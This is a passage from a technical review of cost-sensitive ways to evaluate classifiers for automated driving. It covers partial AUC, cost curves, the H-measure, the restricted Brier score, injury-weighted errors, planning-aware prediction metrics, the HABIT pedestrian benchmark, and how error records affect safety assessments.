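Which model does better can depend heavily on the exact recall required. At a recall of 80%, Model P has a false positive rate of zero and Model Q has one of 40%. Raising the required recall to 100% raises Model P's rate to 100% and leaves Model Q's at 40%.

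A partial area measures only the part of the area under the ROC curve that lies above the required recall, so it doesn't rely on a single point. Above a recall of 0.8, the largest possible area is 0.20. Model Q reaches full recall at a false positive rate of 0.4, so its partial area is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Model P's recall doesn't exceed 0.8 until the false positive rate reaches 1, so its partial area is zero. Dividing each partial area by 0.20 gives the average share of waiting drivers that the model clears over this range of recall, which is 60% for Model Q and zero for Model P.

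Under a requirement of "at least 80%", Model P is better if the engineer plans to operate at exactly 80%, but Model Q is better if the models are ranked by partial area. Someone more worried about needless braking might instead use the area under the curve where the false positive rate is below 0.2. Model P has an area of 0.16 there, out of a possible 0.20, and Model Q has 0.04.

Neither a false positive rate at fixed recall nor a partial area needs a cost ratio, which is convenient but hides a decision about how much needless braking to accept. Going from 80% recall to 100% means braking needlessly for five additional drivers to catch one more with Model P, and for no additional drivers with Model Q. A rule that requires full recall allows both, and would still allow it if the number were 5,000. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification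 Evaluation* that attempts to use only part of the ROC area have not produced a clear meaning in terms of decisions. They add that limiting AUC to a range of thresholds does not answer Hand's objection, because the weights within that range still depend on each model's own scores.

### A range of ratios: cost curves

More often, people have a rough idea of the ratio but cannot agree on a number. They can then plot the cost for every ratio at once. Drummond and Holte, who work on machine learning, proposed a cost curve for this purpose. Its horizontal axis combines the cost ratio with the share of positives:

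x = (cost ratio × share of positives) / (cost ratio × share of positives + share of negatives).

The vertical axis shows the cost as a fraction of the largest possible cost, which a system would incur by getting every case wrong:

height = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false positive rate.

Each threshold gives a straight line from its false positive rate at the left edge to its miss rate at the right edge. The lowest line at each x belongs to the best threshold for that x, and these lowest segments together form the model's cost curve.

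Model P's curve is lower up to x = 2/3, and Model Q's is lower after that. This point corresponds to the ratios at which the models' ranking reversed earlier, which were 2 when half of the drivers go and 18 when 10% do. A reader who knows the ratio and the share of positives can find x and see which model is better and by how much.

A road with frequent, mild conflicts and a road with rare, severe ones can have the same x on a cost curve, because x combines cost and class balance. Flores and colleagues, in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, object that this combination is ambiguous. A cost curve also does not produce a single number for ranking dozens of models.

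### A range of ratios: the H-measure

Hand proposed the H-measure to provide such a number. It averages each model's lowest cost over a distribution of cost ratios that the researcher states in advance and applies to every model. As before, c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, or 1/(1 + cost ratio). Then

H = 1 − (model's average lowest cost) / (average lowest cost of a model that cannot tell the classes apart).

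A useless model gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Hand uses a Beta distribution for c, whose shape between 0 and 1 depends on two parameters. The original default, Beta(2, 2), peaks where misses and false alarms are equally bad. If misses are probably worse, Hand suggests Beta(2, 4), which peaks where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, show how to build the distribution around an expert's best guess. If the guess corresponds to a value g of c, the parameters are

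first parameter = 1 + (k − 2) × g

second parameter = 1 + (k − 2) × (1 − g).

The peak is then at g, and k represents how confident the expert is. They suggest k = 3 as a default. The table gives the results for the ten gaps.

| Distribution of c | Most likely cost ratio | H of Model P | H of Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Beta(2, 4) | 3 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Best guess of 20, k = 3 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
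| Best guess of 20, k = 23 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the expert thinks that a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Model Q is clearly better at that ratio, yet the H-measure is higher for Model P. With k = 3, the distribution is so wide that 47% of its weight falls on ratios below 2, where Model P is better. With k = 23, less than 1% of the weight falls there. An engineer who enters a ratio of 20 and leaves k at its default could choose the wrong model while believing that the score accounts for how much worse a miss is.

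Hand and Anagnostopoulos also propose a default distribution for people who have no guess about c, with its peak at the share of positives. They developed it after hearing from researchers with very unbalanced data, including one whose smaller class made up only 0.032%. In their example of card fraud, a false alarm may cost a phone call and a miss thousands of dollars. If there are 1,000 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, the default treats 1,000 as the most likely ratio of the cost of a miss to that of a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for fraud, but the default assumes that rare events are worse to miss, as the Youden index does. In the simulated left turns, where drivers went 47% of the time, it would peak at a ratio of about 1.1, although a miss there could mean a collision. Hand and Anagnostopoulos acknowledge "an intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" in choosing the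 distribution, and recommend using knowledge of the problem whenever possible.

### A range of ratios: the restricted Brier score

Setting two limits is easier than setting k. The ordinary Brier score is already an average cost in which every value of c from 0 to 1 counts equally. Flores and colleagues restrict the average to an interval from a to b. To do this, they clip each score, which means that they raise any score below a to a and lower any score above b to b:

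restricted score = [average of (outcome − clipped score)² − average of (outcome − clipped outcome)²] / (b − a).

Clipping an outcome of 1 gives b, and clipping an outcome of 0 gives a. The second average is the error that perfect predictions would still have, so a perfect model gets zero. Lower values are better. If the two costs are scaled to add up to 2 and the car acts whenever the model's score exceeds c, the result is the model's average cost over the interval.

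We need probabilities to calculate the score, but so far we have only rankings from models P and Q. A standard recalibration method merges neighbouring gaps into groups until the share of positives never rises from one group to the next down the ranking. It then uses each group's share of positives as the probability for every gap in that group. Model P's top four gaps get a probability of 1 and the other six get 1/6. Model Q's first gap gets 1, the next six get 2/3, and the last three get 0.

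| Cost ratios covered | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary Brier score) | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| 4 to 20 | 0.119 | 0.050 |

Model P is better over the full range of ratios, but between 4 and 20, Model Q's average cost is less than half of Model P's. Recalibrating on the same ten gaps makes both models look better than they are, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't show how they would perform on new drivers.

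Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with models of breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend a preventive drug above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. These thresholds imply that a missed cancer is about 32 to 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. One model, trained with an internal threshold of 2%, had an ordinary Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the other three. When the score was restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, that model was the best of the four, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. Its AUC of 0.591 was lower than that of two of the others, so choosing by AUC would also have led to a different model.

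Within the limits, the score gives equal weight to equal steps of c, not of the cost ratio. If the ratio ranges from 4 to 13,000, as in the rough estimates for errors close to the critical time, half of the weight falls on ratios between 4 and 9, and only about 5% on ratios above 99. Flores and colleagues offer a second version, based on logarithmic loss, that spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, which puts about 60% of the weight above 99. For a range this wide, the choice between the two versions may matter more than the exact limits.

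Any average over cost ratios also depends on which error's cost is held fixed as the ratio changes. Suppose Model P makes one miss, Model Q makes two false alarms, and a miss is equally likely to cost one or five times as much as a false alarm. In units of one false alarm, Model P costs 1 or 5, an average of 3, and Model Q always costs 2, so Model Q is better. In units of one miss, Model P always costs 1, and Model Q costs 2 or 0.4, an average of 1.2, so Model P is better. Flores and colleagues note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that different ways of writing the costs agree at a fixed ratio but can behave differently in averages. Estimating the cost of both errors in dollars for each driving scenario avoids the problem, because it shows whether a high ratio comes from expensive misses or cheap false alarms.

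### A fixed policy

Expected cost at the best cutoff and the H-measure both assume that somebody will tune the threshold separately for each model. In practice, the rule may already be fixed. Baranovski proposes the policy Youden index for such cases. A policy gives each score a probability of action, and the index is

average probability of acting on a positive − average probability of acting on a negative.

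If the policy is a single threshold, this is the Youden index at that threshold. The cost-weighted form multiplies the second average by a number k (unrelated to the k of the H-measure). The result agrees with expected cost only if k equals the number of negatives per positive divided by the cost ratio, which is the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. Multiplying the cost-weighted index by the share of positives gives net benefit under the fixed policy.

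Policies with probabilities between 0 and 1 arise when a system warns a human driver. Suppose the system gives a strong warning for the four highest-scoring gaps and a weak one for the next three. The driver always brakes after a strong warning but may ignore a weak one. At a cost ratio of 20, k is 0.05.

| Weak warnings that the driver heeds | Index of P | Index of Q | Cost-weighted index of P | Cost-weighted index of Q |
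|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Model Q is better only if the driver heeds more than half of the weak warnings, even though misses are 20 times as bad as false alarms. Model Q gives weak warnings for two of the five drivers who go, whereas all three of Model P's weak warnings are false. Net benefit at the best cutoff would have been higher for Model Q, but it does not account for the many people who ignore weak warnings.

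Baranovski also derives a weighted version of AUC from a policy but advises against ranking models by it. In one example, a lender chooses among five applicants who would repay and five who would default. With the first model, the lender approves one who would repay and none who would default. With the second, it approves three who would repay and one who would default. The weighted AUC counts only pairs in which the lender approves one applicant and rejects the other, so it is 1.0 for the first model and 0.86 for the second. The policy Youden index is higher for the second model, at 0.4 compared with 0.2 for the first.

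The index measures a model together with a policy, such as a fixed alarm threshold. If a new model ranks drivers better but gives everyone lower scores, the same threshold will trigger fewer alarms and the index may fall. Lowering the threshold could be enough to fix this. The index is therefore the right measure unless somebody will retune the system, in which case it is misleading.

### What the scores must mean, and how common the event is

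AUC requires neither calibrated scores nor the true share of positives. Most measures that include costs need at least one of them.

| Measure | Calibrated scores? | True share of positives? | Better model on the ten gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at a ratio of 20 | Only if the threshold is calculated from the ratio | Yes | Q |
| False positive rate at full recall | No | No | Q |
| Partial area above 80% recall | No | No | Q |
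| Cost curve | No | Only to find x | P below a ratio of 2, Q above it |
| H-measure | No | Yes | Depends on the cost distribution |
| Brier score for ratios of 4 to 20 | Yes | Yes | Q |
| Policy Youden index | No, but the scores must suit the policy | Only for the cost-weighted form | Depends on the policy |

Calibration matters whenever the car compares a score with a threshold calculated from the costs. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The AUC does not change, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told the risk is 4% and may decline a biopsy. Dividing Model Q's recalibrated scores by ten would lower its highest score to 0.1. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 0.2, so the car would slow for nobody and the net benefit would fall from 0.45 to zero. An engineer can avoid this problem by finding the best cutoff on recorded data,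 as long as they then measure the cost on other cases.

A score that depends on the share of positives loses part of the protection that made AUC attractive, because a test set with too many positives inflates the value of every alarm. Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that case-control data cannot supply the true share. It has to come from another source, such as traffic counts or a fleet's driving logs.

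With that figure, an engineer can reweight the test set to match the road. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues give each case a weight:

weight of a positive = share of positives on the road / share of positives in the test set

weight of a negative = share of negatives on the road / share of negatives in the test set.

They also adjust the scores, because a probability that was correct in the test set will be too high on a road where fewer drivers go. The adjustment uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

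adjusted odds = model's odds × (odds of a positive on the road / odds of a positive in the test set).

Suppose only 10% of drivers on the road go. Each positive among the ten gaps gets a weight of 0.2 and each negative a weight of 1.8. Model Q's scores of 2/3 correspond to odds of 2, which the reweighting reduces to 2/9, a probability of 18%. Model P's scores of 1/6 fall to about 2%. At a cost ratio of 20, the threshold is 4.8%, so the car still slows for the seven gaps Model Q scores highest, but now for only the four Model P scores highest. Net benefit is 0.082 for Model Q and 0.080 for Model P. At this cost ratio, Model P has the higher net benefit if fewer than one driver in 11 goes.

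The secondary-crash model of Han and colleagues, which has a recall of 91% at a false positive rate of 20%, shows how much reweighting can matter. If 20% of cases are positive, as in the test's target ratio, warning at that threshold is better than never warning if a miss is more than 0.9 times as bad as a false warning. In reality 2.5% of crashes are positive, so a miss has to be more than 8.6 times as bad. Calculating net benefit directly from the test set would greatly overestimate the value of the warnings.

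These weights are correct only under label shift, and the earlier example of a busier road is not label shift. Half of the gaps in the test set are large, but on the busier road only 10% are, so 26% of drivers go. Weighting the test set by outcome to match that 26% would make 36% of its gaps large, not 10%. It would also lower the predicted chance that a driver takes a small gap from 20% to 8%, although drivers have not changed. At a cost ratio of 10, the car should slow when that chance is above about 9%, so the weighted prediction would make it keep its speed at small gaps when it should slow.

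The solution here is to weight each large gap by 0.2 and each small one by 1.8, leaving the scores unchanged. This gives the right mix of gap sizes and the right share of positives. Real traffic may also differ from the test set in speed, visibility and many other ways, so the weights should account for any differences that affect the drivers' choices. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of cases missing from the test set, and a few heavily weighted cases can make the result very uncertain.

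If the share of positives on the road is unknown, Flores and colleagues suggest setting a lower and an upper limit and averaging over the range. They spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so for a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls on each side of one in 1,000.

### Are the costs too subjective?

Many researchers will object that a cost ratio is a value judgment, and that a measure anyone can change by choosing another ratio is unsuitable for comparing published models. This objection is partly valid. The results above show that even an obscure choice, such as the spread of a Beta distribution, can change which model scores best, so a researcher could try several distributions and pick the one that favours a preferred model.

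A measure that leaves out error costs still implies a judgment about them. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) works out how common measures for yes-or-no decisions implicitly weight different cost ratios. Accuracy puts all its weight on equal costs. The Brier score puts half its weight on cases in which a false alarm is worse than a miss. Logarithmic loss gives the most weight to extreme ratios, where one kind of error has almost no cost. An engineer would be unlikely to choose any of these weightings for a car. Hand showed that AUC also has an implicit weighting when people read it as a cost.

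Vickers and colleagues argue, more practically, that nobody can use a model that predicts a risk of 40% without knowing whether that is high enough to act on. A car that brakes automatically has a risk threshold, so somebody has already judged, perhaps without noticing, how costly a missed hazard is relative to needless braking. Stating that cost ratio lets other people dispute it.

It is less clear how well rough cost estimates work when they are wrong. Schneider and colleagues report that their cost-based measures remain useful even when the assumed costs are far from the real ones. In one case study, of a wind farm deciding how much electricity to offer a day ahead, they compared each measure's ranking of the models with the ranking by actual payoff, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The cost-based measures had a median agreement of 0.16, and the best conventional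 measure had 0.09. Both values are low, and agreement was sometimes negative even for the cost-based measures. They report better results for loans, but the wind farm case suggests that assumed costs are a poor substitute for real ones.

People who cannot agree on how many times worse one error is than the other can often agree on a range. Vickers and colleagues recommend setting the range before looking at the results, then checking whether one model has the highest net benefit throughout. The rough estimates of this ratio for errors near the critical time ran from 4 to 13,000. On the ten gaps, Model Q is better throughout that range, so people whose ratios differ by a factor of 3,000 should still choose the same model. If only 10% of drivers go, which model is better depends on where in the range the ratio falls, and the most useful next step is to find out how often a needless brake leads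 to a rear-end crash.

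## How can severity that varies from case to case be scored?

A single cost ratio gives every miss the same weight, although a car does far more harm when it hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h than at walking pace. Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025), in *HABIT*, present a benchmark that tests driving software among simulated pedestrians and takes this difference into account. They use an injury curve from a US government report by Yanagisawa and colleagues (2017). For an impact speed of v metres per second,

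chance of a serious injury = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v)).

"Serious" here means level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale of severity.

| Impact speed | In km/h | Chance of a serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 7 | 7% |
| 5 m/s | 18 | 15% |
| 10 m/s | 36 | 43% |
| 14 m/s | 50 | 70% |

Suppose the ten cases in the running example are pedestrians at the kerb, five of whom step into the road. Without braking, a car would hit one of the five at 14 m/s and the other four at 5 m/s. Two models each produce Model P's list, 1111000001, but the first gives its lowest score to the pedestrian who would be hit at 14 m/s, and the second gives it to one of the four who would be hit at 5 m/s.

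If the car brakes for the top four cases, each model misses one pedestrian and raises no false alarms. Both have an AUC of 0.80, and their expected costs are equal at any single cost ratio. But if the miss leads to a collision, the chance of a serious injury is 70% with the first model and 15% with the second.

### Weighting each error by its own harm

The direct solution is to give every case its own costs and add them up:

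total cost = sum of the miss costs of all missed positives + sum of the false alarm costs of all flagged negatives.

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, give a more general formula in which correct decisions can have costs too. The version above measures each error against the correct decision in the same case. For a pedestrian, the cost of a miss could be

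chance of a collision if the system does not react × chance of a serious injury at that speed × cost of a serious injury.

Severity that varies by case should also change when the car brakes. Suppose one miss in 20 leads to a collision, and a serious injury is as bad as 2,000 needless stops. A miss is then as bad as 15 needless stops at 5 m/s and 70 at 14 m/s. If the scores are calibrated, the car should brake when the predicted probability exceeds about 6% at 5 m/s and 1.4% at 14 m/s, so no single threshold suits both speeds.

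A single ratio can still be good enough for comparing models. Lombardo and colleagues tested a version of accuracy that uses one ratio. It stayed well aligned with total cost in almost all of their scenarios, even though the real costs differed from case to case.

A single ratio works if the cases a model misses are, on average, about as harmful as the positives overall. Suppose half of the pedestrians who step out would be hit at 5 m/s and half at 14 m/s. Ten misses that all lead to collisions would cause an average of 4.3 serious injuries if they were a random mix of the two speeds, 1.5 if all were at the lower speed, and 7.0 if all were at the higher speed. Misses may well be more common at high speed, because the model has to predict from further away when the car is moving faster.

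*ROC graphs with instance-varying costs* (Fawcett, 2006) adapted the ROC curve to this problem. As *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs* (2020) describes it, the vertical axis shows the share of the total possible benefit from true positives, and the horizontal axis shows the share of the total possible cost of false alarms. Weighting the five pedestrians by injury risk gives an area of 0.46 for the first model and 0.88 for the second, compared with an ordinary AUC of 0.80 for both.

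This area gives severe misses more weight than mild ones, but it doesn't weigh misses against false alarms. If every collision became twice as harmful, the shares would stay the same, and so would the area. An engineer who wants to weigh the two kinds of error against each other needs the total harm from both.

The harm estimates are also uncertain. Most recordings contain no collision, so someone has to estimate the impact speed, and the result depends heavily on how much braking they assume in the last half-second. Braking at 7 m/s² for just over half a second slows a car from 14 to 10 m/s, which reduces the risk from 70% to 43%. The injury curve also gives a 4% chance of serious injury even at zero speed, so it probably overstates the harm of very slow impacts, and it does not distinguish a child from an adult.

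Weighting also makes a small test set effectively smaller. In the example, one pedestrian accounts for 54% of the weight among the five who stepped out.

### Tuning a model for one decision

Another approach is to choose the model and its threshold to suit the decision they will support. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information*, did this to identify the riskiest drivers, as a company might if it could afford to coach only a few of its staff. They used data from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Of 3,440 drivers, 810 (23.5%) had at least one crash.

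Mao and colleagues compared three models. The first used only background information, such as age, past violations and questionnaire answers. The other two also used how often each driver accelerated, braked or cornered hard. The thresholds for "hard" could range from 0.30 to 0.70 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the second model, they chose the thresholds that maximised AUC. For the third, they chose new thresholds for each number of drivers to be flagged, to maximise precision among those drivers.

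The table shows how many of the flagged drivers had crashed.

| Drivers flagged | Background only (AUC 0.742) | Tuned for AUC (AUC 0.752) | Tuned for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (1%) | 23 | 22 | 29 |
| 103 (3%) | 64 | 62 | 76 |
| 344 (10%) | 187 | 193 | 211 |
| 688 (20%) | 345 | 345 | 367 |

When the company could flag only 1% to 3% of drivers, the model tuned for AUC found fewer of those who crashed than the background model did, despite having a higher AUC. The best threshold for hard braking also depended on the goal, and was 0.46 g for maximizing AUC, 0.70 g for flagging 10% of drivers and 0.48 g for flagging 20%.

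The third model's true lead is probably smaller than the table shows. Mao and colleagues chose its settings from almost 900,000 possible combinations, using drivers who are also included in the table's counts. The search for the highest AUC covered fewer combinations. Only 34 drivers were flagged, so some of the lead of seven could come from choosing settings that happened to suit these drivers. A test on new drivers would show how much.

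Tuning for a decision does not automatically account for severity either. A driver who had any crash counts as one positive, whether the car touched an object or the airbag went off. Mao and colleagues also describe a version that minimises average cost, but it assigns only one cost to each kind of error. Replacing these with a separate cost for each crash would combine their approach with case weighting.

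### Scoring a prediction by its effect on the car's plan

Some errors do no harm because the car would have driven the same way without them. If a red light is about to stop the car, it makes little difference whether the software correctly predicts that a pedestrian will cross beyond the light. The size of an error does not show whether it would change how the car drives. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, trained a model to avoid errors of more than 1 metre in pedestrians' predicted positions. At the one German junction they studied, this reduced the number of cases with an average error above 1 metre by 35%. But an error of 1.5 metres along the pavement may be harmless, while a model that is wrong by only 0.5 metres at the kerb may miss a pedestrian stepping into the road.

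Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, weight errors by their likely effect on the car's plan:

1. They learn a cost function from recordings of human drivers. It penalises leaving the lane, abrupt control and coming close to others, and the path with the lowest cost should resemble the one that the human drove.
2. For each nearby road user, they calculate how strongly this cost changes when the predicted position shifts slightly. They call this the planning sensitivity.
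3. They multiply each prediction error by a weight based on the sensitivity, then average over all road users.

In a simulated example, another vehicle approaches the car head-on, and two predictions of its path are equally inaccurate. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the prediction that the vehicle will veer into the car's path, 0.21 for the prediction that it will veer away, and 0.57 for the path it actually took. A prediction's weight is one plus any amount by which its sensitivity exceeds 0.57, so the first prediction has a weight of 1.33 and the second has a weight of 1.

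That choice of weight penalises the wrong error for safety purposes. The weight increases only when a prediction makes the other vehicle seem more dangerous than it is, much like a false alarm. Predicting that an oncoming vehicle will steer away when it will not is closer to a miss but gets no extra weight. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that inaccurate predictions about a road user who crosses into the car's path can have catastrophic results. Ivanovic and Pavone's method allows other weights, so an engineer could use one that also increases when a prediction understates the danger.

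For a yes-or-no prediction, the engineer could plan the car's movement twice, once for each answer. If the two plans are the same, neither error matters. If they differ, the injury curve can help estimate how much harm the wrong plan would do.

Any such score depends on how the car plans. An earlier measure, the Planning KL Divergence, compares the plans one neural network makes from detected objects with those it makes from the real ones. Ivanovic and Pavone object that a bad result could come from either the detector or the planner. Their cost function avoids relying on one planner, but it was learned from human drivers in Boston and Singapore and still reflects their priorities. A lorry that needs more room to brake would be sensitive to different errors.

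Later work has also found it hard to predict driving performance from a score. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran three learned prediction models with one planner in 9,059 recorded scenes and rated the driving on safety, comfort and efficiency. Scenes with more accurate predictions had worse driving on average, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. This may be partly because slow traffic is easy to predict but lets the car make little progress.

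Their own score rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of predicted paths in critical ones, where the car should be prepared for several possibilities. The score correlated positively with driving performance for all three models, but the correlations were only between 0.18 and 0.27, so it accounts for at most 7% of the variation in driving performance. The correlations were calculated across scenes rather than models, so they are weak evidence that the score would select the best model. A model could also raise its score by predicting implausibly scattered paths, so Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places that a road user could physically reach.

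### Driving the whole system in simulated traffic

Road users in recorded traffic cannot respond to what the car does, and no weighting can correct for this. If the car brakes for a pedestrian in a recording, the pedestrian still behaves as if it had not. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested ten prediction models with two planners in a simulator where other road users do respond. Driving performance was strongly related to accuracy measured while the model was helping to drive, but not to accuracy on recordings. The models' computing speed also mattered, because an accurate prediction is of little use if it arrives late.

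Tran and colleagues counted any approach closer than 1 metre as a collision because one of their planners rarely caused a real one. Their safety measure therefore does not show how badly anyone would have been hurt. HABIT, by Ramesh and colleagues, adds that information. They used 4,730 human movements from motion capture recordings to animate pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Three driving systems (InterFuser, TransFuser and BEVDriver) drove 110 routes among pedestrians who crossed, started to cross or stayed where they were.

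| System and test | Collisions per km | Risk of serious injury | False positive braking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, full benchmark | 5.24 | 11.0% | 0.33 |
| TransFuser, full benchmark | 7.43 | 12.9% | 0.12 |
| BEVDriver, full benchmark | 7.19 | 12.4% | not measured |
| InterFuser, pedestrians who stand still | 0.16 | 8.4% | 0.64 |
| InterFuser, pedestrians crossing from the left | 8.35 | 12.2% | 0.09 |

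If the injury risk is an average per collision, InterFuser would cause about 0.57 serious injuries per kilometre and TransFuser 0.96. TransFuser has 42% more collisions than InterFuser but would cause 67% more serious injuries, so counting collisions would understate the difference between them. A risk of 11% corresponds to about 13 km/h on the injury curve, so the impacts are mostly slow.

The tests with only one kind of pedestrian help explain InterFuser's errors. It often stopped for people standing still, in one case for 12 seconds. When pedestrians came from the left, it tended to predict that they would move in the opposite direction, so it braked late. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such crossings in its training data.

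The false positive braking rate is the share of braking events in which no pedestrian was crossing. It equals one minus precision, so unlike a real false positive rate, it depends on how many pedestrians cross. This is one reason the same system has a rate of 0.64 among people standing still and 0.09 among people crossing from the left. By this definition, the first figure should be 1, because nobody crosses in that test. It may be lower because the calculation treats some of the braking as justified for other reasons, such as traffic ahead.

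The rate also cannot show how much needless braking comes with InterFuser's lower number of injuries. Measuring this requires the number of needless brakes per kilometre, which depends on how often each system brakes. With that number, an engineer could directly compare the total harm from injuries and needless braking under InterFuser and TransFuser.

Five collisions per kilometre is not a forecast for real streets, because the benchmark places many pedestrians near the car's route and the approaching car can trigger their movements. The simulated pedestrians steer around walls and parked cars but can collide with moving vehicles, whereas a real pedestrian might stop or jump back. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the pedestrians could be placed more realistically.

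The same systems had almost no collisions per kilometre on CARLA's standard test, whose pedestrians follow simple scripts. Changing the simulated pedestrians was enough to make the results far worse, so HABIT is more useful for finding weaknesses, such as InterFuser's trouble with pedestrians from the left, than for estimating how many people a car would injure.

### What a record of errors has to contain

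Records from cars on the road can serve as test data, but they may show that the software made an error without showing whether it was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad calculate how this missing information affects a safety assessment. Their example is a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow an automated car's plan or intervene. Before seeing the record, an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and assumes that neither kind of error can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. Salako and Muhammad then find the lowest confidence in the monitor that is consistent with these beliefs and the record.

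Leaving the type of error out of the record makes no difference until an error occurs. Suppose the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the record shows the type of error, the monitor needs roughly 10 trillion more decisions without an error before the assessor can be as confident as before. If the record omits the type, the assessor would calculate that only about a thousandth as many are needed.

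An assessor can become more confident in a monitor when the record doesn't separate misses from false alarms, although having less information should not raise confidence. This happens because a reliable monitor might almost never miss a hazard, so that its few errors are nearly all false alarms. A single miss would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not so reliable. A record that doesn't give the type of error hides this evidence, because even a reliable monitor makes an error occasionally. To remain cautious, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible division of the errors into misses and false alarms, and use the lowest confidence.

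An error-free record can mislead an assessor if the data come from unusually easy conditions. The main calculation treats decisions as independent, but a car may spend a long time in the same light traffic. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about independence, the lowest confidence first rises as error-free decisions accumulate and then falls towards zero. A very long run without errors may only reflect easy conditions, in which even an unsafe monitor could avoid errors.

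The type of an error is sometimes hard to determine. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have been needless or it may have prevented a collision. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

Salako and Muhammad leave out severity, so a miss that would lead to an impact at 5 m/s counts the same as one that would lead to an impact at 14 m/s. But their sample record includes the car's speed, its distance from the nearest relevant object and how fast it is approaching that object. Engineers could use these figures to estimate the impact speed for each miss and, when the object is a pedestrian, the chance of a serious injury.
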